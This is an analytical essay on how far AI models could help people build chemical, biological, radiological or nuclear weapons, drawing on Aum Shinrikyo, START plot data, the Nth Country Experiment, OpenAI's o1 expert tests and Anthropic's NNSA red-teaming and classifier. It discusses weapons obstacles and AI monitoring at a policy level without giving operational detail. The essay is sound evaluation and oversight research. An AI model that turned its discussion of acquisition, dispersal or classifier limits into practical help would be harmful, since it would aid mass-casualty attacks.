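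Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, attributes the biological failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. When the cult tested its toxin on mice, they showed no ill effects, and a member who fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned showed no sign of poisoning. Aum's leaders therefore had good evidence that the toxin didn't work, but they sprayed it anyway. According to CNAS, they also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

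*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, a study from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, finds similar faults in the rest of the cult's weapons work, including fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and a capricious leadership. This makes bungling a weaker explanation for the contrast between the chemical and biological programmes, because faults that affected both can't by themselves explain why only the biological one failed. They could explain it if a badly run organisation can get results more easily in chemistry than in biology, but that would itself be a difference between the two domains.

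Historians also disagree about why the cult used a vaccine strain of anthrax, which could not have caused the mass deaths it wanted. The usual explanation is a mistake, perhaps a clerical one. Others have suggested that the release was only a rehearsal, or that somebody sabotaged the project. Danzig's team proposed that the cult knew it had a vaccine strain and planned to make it dangerous. Bleek finds this plausible but speculative, and thinks the plan was almost certainly beyond the members' abilities. A knowledgeable adviser could have corrected a simple mistake in one sentence, but the plan Danzig's team proposed would have required far more than information.

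Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that nobody at Aum had skills suited to the agents it chose (*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview). In her view, skill with one pathogen barely carries over to another, so a group that fails with one agent and switches to a second has to start again. She adds that secret programmes tend to promote loyal people over competent ones and to stop staff from sharing what they learn.

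If she is right about pathogens, practical skill may not transfer reliably even within biology, and there is little reason to expect it to transfer to chemistry. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text about every agent, so it doesn't need retraining when its user switches from one to another. It could have supplied some of the bacteriology that Endo lacked. Aum's chemists needed less help, so the same model might have given the group more uplift in biology than in chemistry, although chemistry was the more dangerous programme.

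Advice alone probably would not have rescued the biological programme. Bleek thinks it had several problems, each enough to make it fail. The cult probably never had a dangerous organism. If it had, its members would probably have struggled to grow the organism, infected themselves, and still spread it badly. Help with any one step would therefore have changed little.

### Counts of chemical and biological plots

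Gupta and colleagues took the historical success rates in their study from a database called POICN, which START maintains. Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, introduced it with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. It covers ideologically motivated plots as well as attacks. Gupta and colleagues left out vague "protoplots", such as a laptop containing information about pathogens with no other sign of a plan, and cases in which someone held a weapon only to make threats. They counted these plots with an apparent intent to release an agent:

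| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Plots | 387 | 89 |
| Agent used | 214 (55%) | 23 (26%) |
| 100 or more casualties | 11 (3%) | 0 |

Chemical plots were about twice as likely as biological plots to end in the use of an agent. If the plots were independent, the difference of 29 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

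The zero in the last row is much weaker evidence. If biological plots had caused mass casualties at the chemical rate, the chance of seeing none in 89 plots would still be

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{11}{387}\right)^{89} \approx 0.08.$$

The comparison is even weaker among plots that reached the point of use. About 5% of chemical uses caused 100 or more casualties. If biological uses were equally likely to do so, there would still be about a 30% chance that none of 23 did. The counts therefore show that biological plotters got as far as using an agent less often, but they are little evidence of how much harm a typical use would do.

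Because of that zero, Gupta and colleagues had to base their biological threshold for mass casualties, 4%, on four plots with 10 or more casualties. They based the chemical threshold, 3%, on plots with 100 or more. A biological plan therefore needed a higher estimated chance of mass casualties than a chemical one to exceed its threshold, although biological plots have historically been less successful.

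### Why the two rates are hard to compare

The plotters chose their own weapons. Someone with access to an industrial chemical will tend to plan around it, so many chemical plots required little or no chemistry. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), an update that covers 593 events up to 2024, lists 22 by anti-abortion extremists, all of which reached the attack stage. Attackers of abortion clinics commonly used a foul-smelling acid that they did not have to make. Such events raise the success rate for chemical plots but are not evidence of how hard it is to produce a nerve agent.

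A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the comparison. Suppose that 65% of plotters who can get a ready-made agent go on to use it, compared with 20% of those who have to make one, for both chemical and biological agents. If 300 of the 387 chemical plots and 12 of the 89 biological plots involved ready-made agents, the overall rates would be 55% and 26%, the same as in the table. In this example, making a biological weapon is no harder than making a chemical one, and the rates differ only because a larger share of the chemical plotters could get a ready-made agent.

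Easy access to ready-made chemicals adds to the danger, and a government deciding which attacks to prepare for should count these chemicals because attackers will use them. But a developer that wants to know whether laboratory skill carries over between domains needs to compare people who had to make their agents, and these totals don't separate those people from the rest.

START's database also draws only on public sources, so it will usually miss plots that were quietly abandoned. A failed biological release may go unnoticed too, whereas a chemical release that makes people choke attracts attention at once. Aum's attacks with ineffective toxin went unnoticed, and the details emerged because the cult later killed people with sarin and its members went to prison. Other groups may have sprayed something harmless and never told anyone. If such releases are missing, the data understate how likely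 biological plotters were to use an agent and overstate how dangerous they were when they did.

The plots are also not independent of each other. Binder traces the main surges in attacks to Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. A single group in China was responsible for 22 of the events in 1998. At least 43% of all attacks took place during an active insurgency. Insurgents often have territory, money and time that a lone plotter does not, and Binder warns against grouping the two together. A few organisations may account for much of the chemical success rate, so the 10-point margin of error is too small.

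A fairer test would follow the same people across both domains. Binder reports 51 events in which plotters explored both chemical and biological agents, nearly 40% of all events involving biological agents. If those who got further with one type of agent also tended to get further with the other, that would be evidence that competence with one carries over to the other. If most of them dropped biological agents and continued with chemical ones, as Aum did, that would suggest that biological weapons are harder for the same people to make. The summary statistics do not show which happened, but the case records might.

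The database has the least evidence on the attacks that developers fear most. About half of the biological events involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person, and every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used one. Most of the people in the database had little scientific skill. Their cases are a reasonable guide to how unskilled attackers fared without AI, but they can't show what a competent group could do with a contagious pathogen.

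### What stands in the way of a chemical weapon

Only 11 of 387 plots caused 100 or more casualties, so the chemical success rate does not mean that an effective weapon is easy to make. Even Aum, which had millions of dollars, fell far short of the apocalypse it wanted. Four obstacles recur in policy discussions: getting controlled precursors, making enough of the agent, surviving the work and spreading the agent.

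The Chemical Weapons Convention groups the toxic chemicals and precursors of most concern into three schedules, according to their danger and their legitimate uses. Members must declare facilities that handle more than set amounts, accept inspections and restrict certain exports. The treaty entered into force in 1997, two years after the Tokyo attack, so Aum's easy access to materials is a poor guide to what a similar group would face today. Aum's greater success with chemical than biological weapons may also partly reflect the weaker controls of the time, rather than chemical weapons being inherently easier to make.

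Advice cannot supply a controlled chemical or make a cautious seller hand one over. But it might help someone plan purchases or avoid mistakes that attract attention, so developers have reason to test models on acquisition as well as laboratory science. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that export controls also force covert biological programmes to combine materials and equipment from different sources, which may not work well together. Chemical programmes presumably have the same problem. A good technical adviser could help with it, so a model might too, even where it can't help a programme evade the controls themselves.

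Advice could help considerably with the technical side of making enough of the agent, because scaling up a process creates problems that an experienced chemist would recognise from a description. Advice can't supply the space, equipment and money, or hide the activity from neighbours. Aum had all those resources, and Danzig's team called the police "remarkably lax". Even so, when police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult was alarmed enough to dismantle its chemical and biological facilities.

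The hazard to the maker is harder to classify. A model could help a novice by warning them about what is dangerous. But safe handling also depends on proper facilities and practised habits, and a serious mistake may kill the maker before they can learn from it. Many pathogens are also dangerous to handle, but a contaminated culture often just fails to grow, while a mistake with a toxic chemical can kill at once.

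Aum had trouble dispersing both its chemical and its biological agents. According to CNAS, one pump "spouted like a whale", and when the sprayers worked, the wind often carried the material away from the target. A model could help someone understand the general problem and find flaws in a plan, but building a working device still takes engineering skill and testing, and an outdoor attack depends on conditions that nobody controls. Some knowledge about dispersal applies to both kinds of weapon, but a living agent also has to survive being dispersed.

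### The RAND argument from chemistry to biology

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published in December 2025, Brent and McKelvey reason in the opposite direction, from a success in chemistry to the danger in biology. They think developers underestimate biological risk by assuming that would-be attackers lack tacit knowledge and that a model can't supply it.

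Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built and detonated a large bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, but he carried out difficult chemical syntheses with information from the internet and kept detailed notes. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's account of their paper, reports their claim that this work was easily more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require. They reason that if an untrained man could do the harder task from written sources, others could do the easier one.

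They then break technical success down into elements that someone can put into words, such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, and ask whether AI models can supply the words. In conversations with three models from 2024, they judged the guidance on producing a live virus to be accurate, and they concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. The paper's first version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (June 2025), more bluntly called it a mistake to assume that such weapons require any tacit knowledge.

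The dispute is partly about how to define tacit knowledge. Under Brent and McKelvey's definition, anything a model can explain is no longer tacit. Models can describe many steps, which shows that tacit knowledge was never a barrier to those steps, but other parts of the work may still depend on it.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. An AI assistant may be largely unable to teach bodily skill, such as the muscle memory for handling a pipette. It could pass on "weak" tacit knowledge, which is made up of tricks that a person could explain but nobody has bothered to write down. It might also replace some "communal" knowledge, which comes from combining several people's expertise, because it can draw on many fields at once.

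### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case for tacit knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not name the RAND paper in her article, but she responds directly to this kind of argument. She objects that analysts treat tacit knowledge as tips that somebody could write down, when much of it is held by people who don't know they have it, shared across teams, or built into an organisation's habits. Explicit instructions also need adapting to each laboratory, and a novice can't tell when a model's suggestions are wrong.

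Her evidence comes mainly from state programmes. When the Soviet Union moved production of its anthrax weapon to a plant in Kazakhstan, the staff had samples and extensive protocols but needed five years to succeed, and they had to work alongside scientists from the institute that had designed the weapon. In the interview, she also describes a young scientist from Belgium who spent about a year at a laboratory in New York learning one technique for growing a virus. He mastered it there but could not repeat it at home, possibly because the water was different.

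Another of her examples partly supports Brent and McKelvey. For years, Western physicists could not match Soviet measurements of the quality of sapphire and suspected that the Soviets had made them up. A visiting Russian scientist then showed British colleagues that the trick was to grease a thread with human skin oil instead of animal fat. A model that had read about this trick could explain it in one sentence. But the British team still needed about a year of practice to get the same results.

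She also argues that living agents change with their surroundings and with how people handle them, while chemical agents are more stable. A biological procedure can therefore have fewer steps than a chemical one and still be harder to repeat, which undermines a comparison based on complexity in the Breivik case.

### Whether the analogy holds

Breivik's case shows that lack of formal training is not a dependable barrier. But it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and it doesn't show how many others tried something similar and gave up or hurt themselves. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, his notes also show that following written instructions was not enough, and that he repeatedly had to work out what had gone wrong. He seems to have acquired practical skill by himself, so his case doesn't show that such skill is unnecessary.

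Bleek notes that Breivik's manifesto recommended biological weapons, particularly anthrax, but that no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium or the means to produce and spread it. The only person in the RAND argument who demonstrably mastered difficult chemistry did not do the same in biology, though this is weak evidence because he may never have seriously tried.

The Breivik case is also hard to use as evidence about AI, because he succeeded without it. If written sources and persistence are enough, the tacit-knowledge barrier was already low, and a model's uplift over a search engine might be small. Brent and McKelvey could reply that few people are as patient as Breivik and that a model would help those who are less patient. That is plausible, but neither the Breivik case nor their conversations with models can test it, because no novice tried to follow the models' advice.

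Hong and colleagues had novices follow advice from newer AI models than the ones Brent and McKelvey questioned, and found no clear benefit on the full set of core tasks. Many novices learned to grow cells even without models, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account less well. But few could combine the skills, which she would expect.

Her evidence also has limits. The Soviet plants were meant to produce weapons on an industrial scale and to military requirements. A small group trying to start an outbreak of a contagious disease would need far less, so several of the later stages she describes, such as scaling up production, would matter less to it. Her cases are also decades old, and the scientists in them had no AI model trained on most of the published literature that could examine a photograph of a failed experiment and advise them.

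Breivik's success is a good reason to doubt any safety argument that relies on attackers being untrained, but it is weak evidence that work with living agents is no harder than his chemistry was. Aum's experience suggests that it is harder, though the caveat about its mismatched staff applies.

A developer that rejects the RAND analogy because practical skill depends on the material should be equally wary of reasoning from biology to chemistry. If living agents are harder to work with than chemicals, a trial in which novices fail at biology is weak evidence that they would fail at chemistry with help from the same model.

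## Nuclear design exercises, stolen material and expert testing

Advice could take a chemical or biological project a long way, and the disputes over Aum and Breivik are about how far. Nuclear capability is the hardest to infer from biological evaluations because advice helps most with design, while the main obstacle is getting fissile material. The best-known evidence that design is one of the easier parts of building a nuclear weapon comes from a 1960s experiment at a US weapons laboratory.

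### The Nth Country Experiment

In early 1964 four states had nuclear weapons, and American analysts called the question of which country would get them next the "Nth country problem". That spring the laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from public sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), all three had little or no experience with nuclear physics.

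According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US documents, the physicists could use the laboratory's computers. To keep the test fair, they had to avoid classified information and communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, said the writing requirement was meant to avoid leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

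In April 1967, after about three person-years of work, the physicists staged a hypothetical test of their final design, a plutonium bomb. They had picked the harder of two designs, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers said that a real government might care more about quick results. The physicists thought they had some advantages over the far more distinguished scientists of the wartime Manhattan Project, because they knew from the start that a bomb could work and could read two decades of published research.

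An AI model trained on that literature might have saved the team time, but they produced a design without one. A weaker team might gain more. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. A model might therefore help less able people a great deal with design, but they would still need to obtain plutonium.

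### Doubts about the design

The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks people read too much into the experiment. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) concluded that "we have no evidence that it was a success" and pointed out that government censors removed the passages that would show whether the design was any good. According to the surviving fragments of the laboratory's critique, its own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers. The laboratory had used computer codes that the physicists did not have. Its reviewers also thought the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. The main evidence for success was Dobson's memory, decades later, that Frank had told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

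Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 make that conclusion look too strong. When Frank introduced the physicists' secret briefings, he listed only two unclassified facts about the experiment, and one was that it had succeeded. A State Department official described the result as a workable design. Neither explained what counted as success, and the official may have just repeated what the laboratory told him. Still, someone who knew the classified answer thought the physicists had done what the laboratory asked.

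The standard for success also depends on who wants the bomb. The experiment concerned governments, which would want a large explosion and good reason to expect one. Wellerstein notes that a terrorist group could settle for a much smaller explosion, so he considers the experiment of little use for assessing nuclear terrorism.

Secret design information was probably not the decisive barrier for a small, able team. That agrees with the Carnegie Endowment's judgement that most states could design an early-generation weapon. But nobody in the experiment had to obtain material, make a component or assemble anything.

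### What a paper design leaves out

An appendix to the project's report, quoted by the National Security Archive, calls plutonium production the major expense, at about $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them, in dollars of the time. The running costs included the salaries of several hundred people. If "several hundred" means 300, the plants would use 300 person-years of labour in their first year, compared with three for the whole design. An AI model that did all the design work would save the equivalent of about 1% of that labour.

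A large industrial plant is also hard to hide and depends on equipment that governments control. These problems face any state that wants a bomb, and they are nearly insurmountable for a group without territory, which would have to steal fissile material or buy it from someone who had stolen it.

A builder then has to turn the material into precise parts, combine them with explosives and electronics, and survive the work. A mistake could waste material that the group cannot replace. A biology novice whose cells die can usually start again, and participants in the Active Site trial could repeat each task as often as they liked. Persistence is therefore less useful in a nuclear project, and so is a model that helps people learn from their failures.

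The usual source on the skills involved is a 1995 article by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that weapons designers depend on judgement acquired through practice and from each other. Designers propose ideas for review by senior colleagues who have seen earlier designs succeed or fail. If a generation of designers retired without training the next, their successors would partly have to reinvent the weapon, even if they had all the documents.

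The Nth Country Experiment, in which three beginners produced a design with no such training, can be reconciled with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. They were concerned with the judgement that lets designers trust a weapon, and the laboratory's reviewers found the young physicists overconfident in this respect. Wellerstein likewise says that the hardest part is knowing that a design will work. American and Soviet designers gained their confidence from thousands of test explosions. Frank himself doubted that anybody could pass on the secret of the bomb in "a few pieces of paper".

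An AI model could do some of what a senior colleague does, such as spotting an error in a calculation, but it could not supply judgement based on secret test results unless those results were in its training data. This kind of tacit knowledge matters mostly to governments that want a reliable arsenal, so the need for it is less reassuring when a group would accept a high risk of failure. Selden, who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, thought a technically skilled terrorist group with a lot of resources could build a weapon.

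### Records of stolen material

Gupta and colleagues took the historical success rate for their nuclear smuggling scenario from START's unpublished database of radioactive and nuclear material that has gone missing. The database contains 23 known thefts or unauthorised transfers of "high-threat" nuclear material. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of these cases, leaving 4 (17%) unrecovered. They recovered this kind of material more often than any other kind in the database.

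The table sets this beside the rates from START's database of plots.

| | Cases counted | Number | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Plots to release an agent | 387 | 214 used one | 55% |
| Biological | Plots to release an agent | 89 | 23 used one | 26% |
| Radiological | Plots to release an agent | 42 | 3 used one | 7% |
| Nuclear | Known thefts or transfers of material | 23 | 4 not recovered | 17% |

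The nuclear figure is not comparable with the others because everyone in the nuclear row already had the material, which is the hardest thing to get, while the other rows include plotters who never obtained anything. If, for illustration, one attempted theft in ten succeeded, the chance of stealing material and keeping it would be under 2%.

Other errors could make the 17% too low. Police probably discover many thefts by catching someone trying to sell the material, so a theft that nobody noticed would be missing from the 23 and would very likely be a success. The 17% is also imprecise because there are so few cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 37%. Unrecovered material may be lost or sitting unused, and it may be far too little for a weapon.

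The record still supports the view that getting fissile material is the main obstacle for non-state groups, but it also shows that this barrier is imperfect. A group that got enough material would next face design and engineering problems that a model could help with. Nuclear uplift for non-state groups is therefore small mainly because governments guard the material, and it would grow if they guarded it less well.

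### Radiological devices

A dirty bomb needs no fissile material, so none of this reasoning applies to it directly. Even so, only 3 of the 42 radiological plots (7%) reached the point of use. The confidence interval is roughly 2% to 19%, and even its upper end is below the rate for biological plots. The worst radiological plot caused 50 casualties.

The main obstacle is probably obtaining a radioactive source strong enough to do serious harm, since most civilian sources are too weak and regulators watch the strong ones more closely. Handling a strong source is also dangerous for the plotter. A model cannot provide the source, but some strong sources are in ordinary civilian use, unlike fissile material, so good planning might help someone more in reaching a strong source than in reaching fissile material.

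That makes Amazon's trial result, which found material uplift only in radiological planning, hard to interpret. The uplift matters a good deal if the model helped with acquisition, but if it mostly improved later steps, a real plotter would usually fail before benefiting from it. In either case, a biology test would be a poor guide, because a radiological plot involves no living material and little of the laboratory work those tests cover.

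### OpenAI's reasons for treating nuclear risk separately

In its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI again cited classified expertise, physical barriers and the limits of studying the problem outside a classified setting. It also cited legal controls on information and equipment. The company plans to keep developing threat models and to consult national security bodies about how to assess the risk.

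The physical barriers are a good reason to think that a chatbot adds little to the danger from a lone attacker. Secrecy probably also lowers the risk by keeping some dangerous knowledge out of the training data. But it also prevents OpenAI from checking whether that knowledge was kept out, and a developer's inability to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is small.

When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. This practice has no effect for nuclear capability because the higher risk tiers set no nuclear threshold.

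OpenAI says these reasons apply to "nuclear and radiological threats", but they are all about nuclear weapons. It gives no separate argument for leaving radiological devices out of the higher tiers, and the argument from fissile material doesn't apply to them.

### OpenAI's expert tests of o1

OpenAI once published results from direct tests in this area, having assessed o1, an early reasoning model, in 2024 with two sets of questions and a series of expert conversations. One set had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, with an emphasis on preventing proliferation. The other had difficult questions about expert and tacit knowledge that was unclassified but potentially sensitive.

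OpenAI recruited nine radiological and nuclear specialists with experience in industry and government to question a version of the model without safety training and rate how much it could help someone create a weapon. Of the 42 conversations, 32 received a final rating of Low risk and 10 received Medium. Four were first rated High, but additional experts lowered all four ratings. The version with safety training refused all the prompts from the Medium and High conversations.

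OpenAI sent a conversation to more experts only if the first expert rated it High or above, so further review could lower a rating that was too high but would have missed a dangerous answer that the first expert underrated. The sample was also small. If the 42 conversations had been independent, finding none with a final rating of High would still be consistent with dangerous help in up to 7% of conversations.

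OpenAI acknowledged that it could not properly assess some steps in weapons development because it had used no classified information. It said that a comprehensive test would need the US Department of Energy. Based on the unclassified evidence, it believed that o1 with its safeguards could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon.

That judgement is now out of date, because models have improved enormously since 2024. But the method could be used again, and it shows that a developer can learn something about a model's nuclear ability without using classified information. Experts can at least notice when a model starts giving better answers about the unclassified steps, which OpenAI's biology tests could not have shown.

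### Anthropic's work with the NNSA

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff, who have access to nuclear secrets, spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the findings were too sensitive to disclose.

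The partners then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts nuclear-related conversations into harmless and concerning ones. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with people who lack security clearances, and Anthropic based the classifier on that list. Because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations with the NNSA or see the agency's secrets, they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

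The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, whereas hardly any would be in real use. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, so the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 4%.

Even a 1% false-positive rate would matter if concerning conversations are rare. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is concerning, then among 100,000 conversations the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so roughly nine flags in ten would be mistakes. Anthropic found false alarms once it began monitoring a share of real conversations, for example when users discussed news from the Middle East. It reduced them by having a second system review flagged conversations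 together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who had not known it was in use.

A classifier identifies what people ask about but doesn't measure whether the model's answers would help them. It is useful partly because a developer can block worrying conversations without first determining how capable the model is. But the developer still has to know which questions are worrying, and Anthropic learned this from nuclear specialists rather than from its knowledge of biology.

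The partnership's future became uncertain in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology during a dispute over military use of Claude. In March, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, but the spokesperson did not say whether the nuclear testing would continue. The wider dispute was still in court in October, when Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider a 2–1 ruling on the company's designation as a supply-chain risk (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). If the testing has stopped, Anthropic has lost its best source of evidence about nuclear capability, and its 2026 thresholds for chemical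 and biological weapons don't replace it.

### What secrecy keeps outsiders from checking

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb as security theatre. She argues that a model's capability is limited by its training data, so if Claude wasn't trained on nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

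The Nth Country Experiment is a reason to doubt the last step, because the physicists had no secrets either. A perhaps better reason is that the US Energy Department, before releasing their report, removed even the list of unclassified publications the team had consulted. Officials evidently thought that knowing which public sources matter would help someone. Language models are good at finding the relevant sources among millions, so a model might be useful without containing any secrets.

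Khlaaf could still be right that Claude's help would be negligible, but outsiders cannot tell because the NNSA has not published how Claude performed, which questions it asked or how it marked the answers. They also cannot judge whether a later model has improved, compare different companies' models, or check whether biology scores predict nuclear ability, which requires results from several models in both subjects.

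US law would make it difficult to publish more. Livermore gave its young physicists security clearances because any weapons design they produced would be secret from the moment they created it, even though they worked only from public material. Testing AI models today raises a similar problem. A developer without clearance could not recognise a sound design if a model produced one, and a government expert who did recognise it might not be free to tell the developer what was right about it.

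Some information seems safe to release, such as the number of experts, the types of user they imitated, the date of the latest test and whether the model did better than its predecessor. OpenAI published most of this for o1. Publishing the same details about a classified test would not let outsiders verify its conclusion, but it would show them how thorough and recent the work was.

### Governments that already have material or plants

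The argument that fissile material is the main bottleneck assumes a user who has none. A government with a store of plutonium or a working enrichment plant has already passed that bottleneck, so help with engineering could matter much more to it.

The gain would probably be in time. Suppose a state needs five years to produce its material and three years for the design and engineering, and does both at once. The time to a first weapon is

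$$T = \max(T_{\text{material}},\ T_{\text{engineering}}),$$

which is five years. If AI cuts the engineering to two years, the state still has to wait five years for its material. A state that already has the material would be ready in two years instead of three. (The numbers are invented.) Other governments would then have a year less to notice the project and respond.

Experts who advise governments seem to agree that states with strong technical expertise and resources would benefit most from AI. Such states can afford custom models and may have secret data to train them on. *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study with funding from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, found this view among specialists in all three kinds of weapon, who were surveyed and interviewed over a year. Bajema and Zarka summarise the effect on nuclear weapons as "efficiency, not accessibility",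 meaning that AI helps existing programmes but does not make it easier for newcomers to start one.

In biology, developers usually worry most about novices, but for nuclear weapons the greater concern is skilled users. Gupta and colleagues excluded skilled people, reasoning that they are already capable without a model. That makes sense for a policy about novices, but it leaves out every user with a realistic chance of building a nuclear weapon.

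The objection has limits. A government with a nuclear programme already has nuclear engineers, so it may have less to learn from a general-purpose model than a novice would. A commercial developer's safeguards also make no difference if the government trains its own system on secret data or adapts an open-weight model. Many states could build a nuclear weapon but have chosen not to, and Bajema and Zarka stress that intent is often decisive. The most worrying user is probably a state with nuclear material, a reason to hurry and too few experienced engineers.

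Some governments' nuclear laboratories already use AI routinely. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, the successor to the laboratory that ran the Nth Country Experiment, when Trump issued his order. Lawrence Livermore's nearly 10,000 employees also do a great deal of science unrelated to weapons, so its use of Claude is not evidence that the model speeds up weapons work. Bajema and Zarka add that several nuclear-armed states are trying out AI in early warning and targeting, which could make war by mistake more likely. Tests of whether a model can help build a weapon would not detect that danger.

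A developer could study how much a model would help a government's nuclear weapons programme without involving any weapons work. It might give experienced engineers a civil nuclear project, let half of them use the model, and compare how long the two groups take. The result would be more relevant to a state programme than any virology score, although people with access to classified information would still have to judge how far it applies to weapons.

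One existing threshold nearly covers this case. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes a risk from AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and it names weapons development as one field where this could threaten international security. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of this threshold because it had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's own AI progress and was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic is therefore using AI research as a proxy for weapons research here, as it uses biology elsewhere. AI researchers can run most of their experiments on a computer, while weapons engineers have to make and test physical parts, so a model could speed up the two kinds of work by very different amounts.
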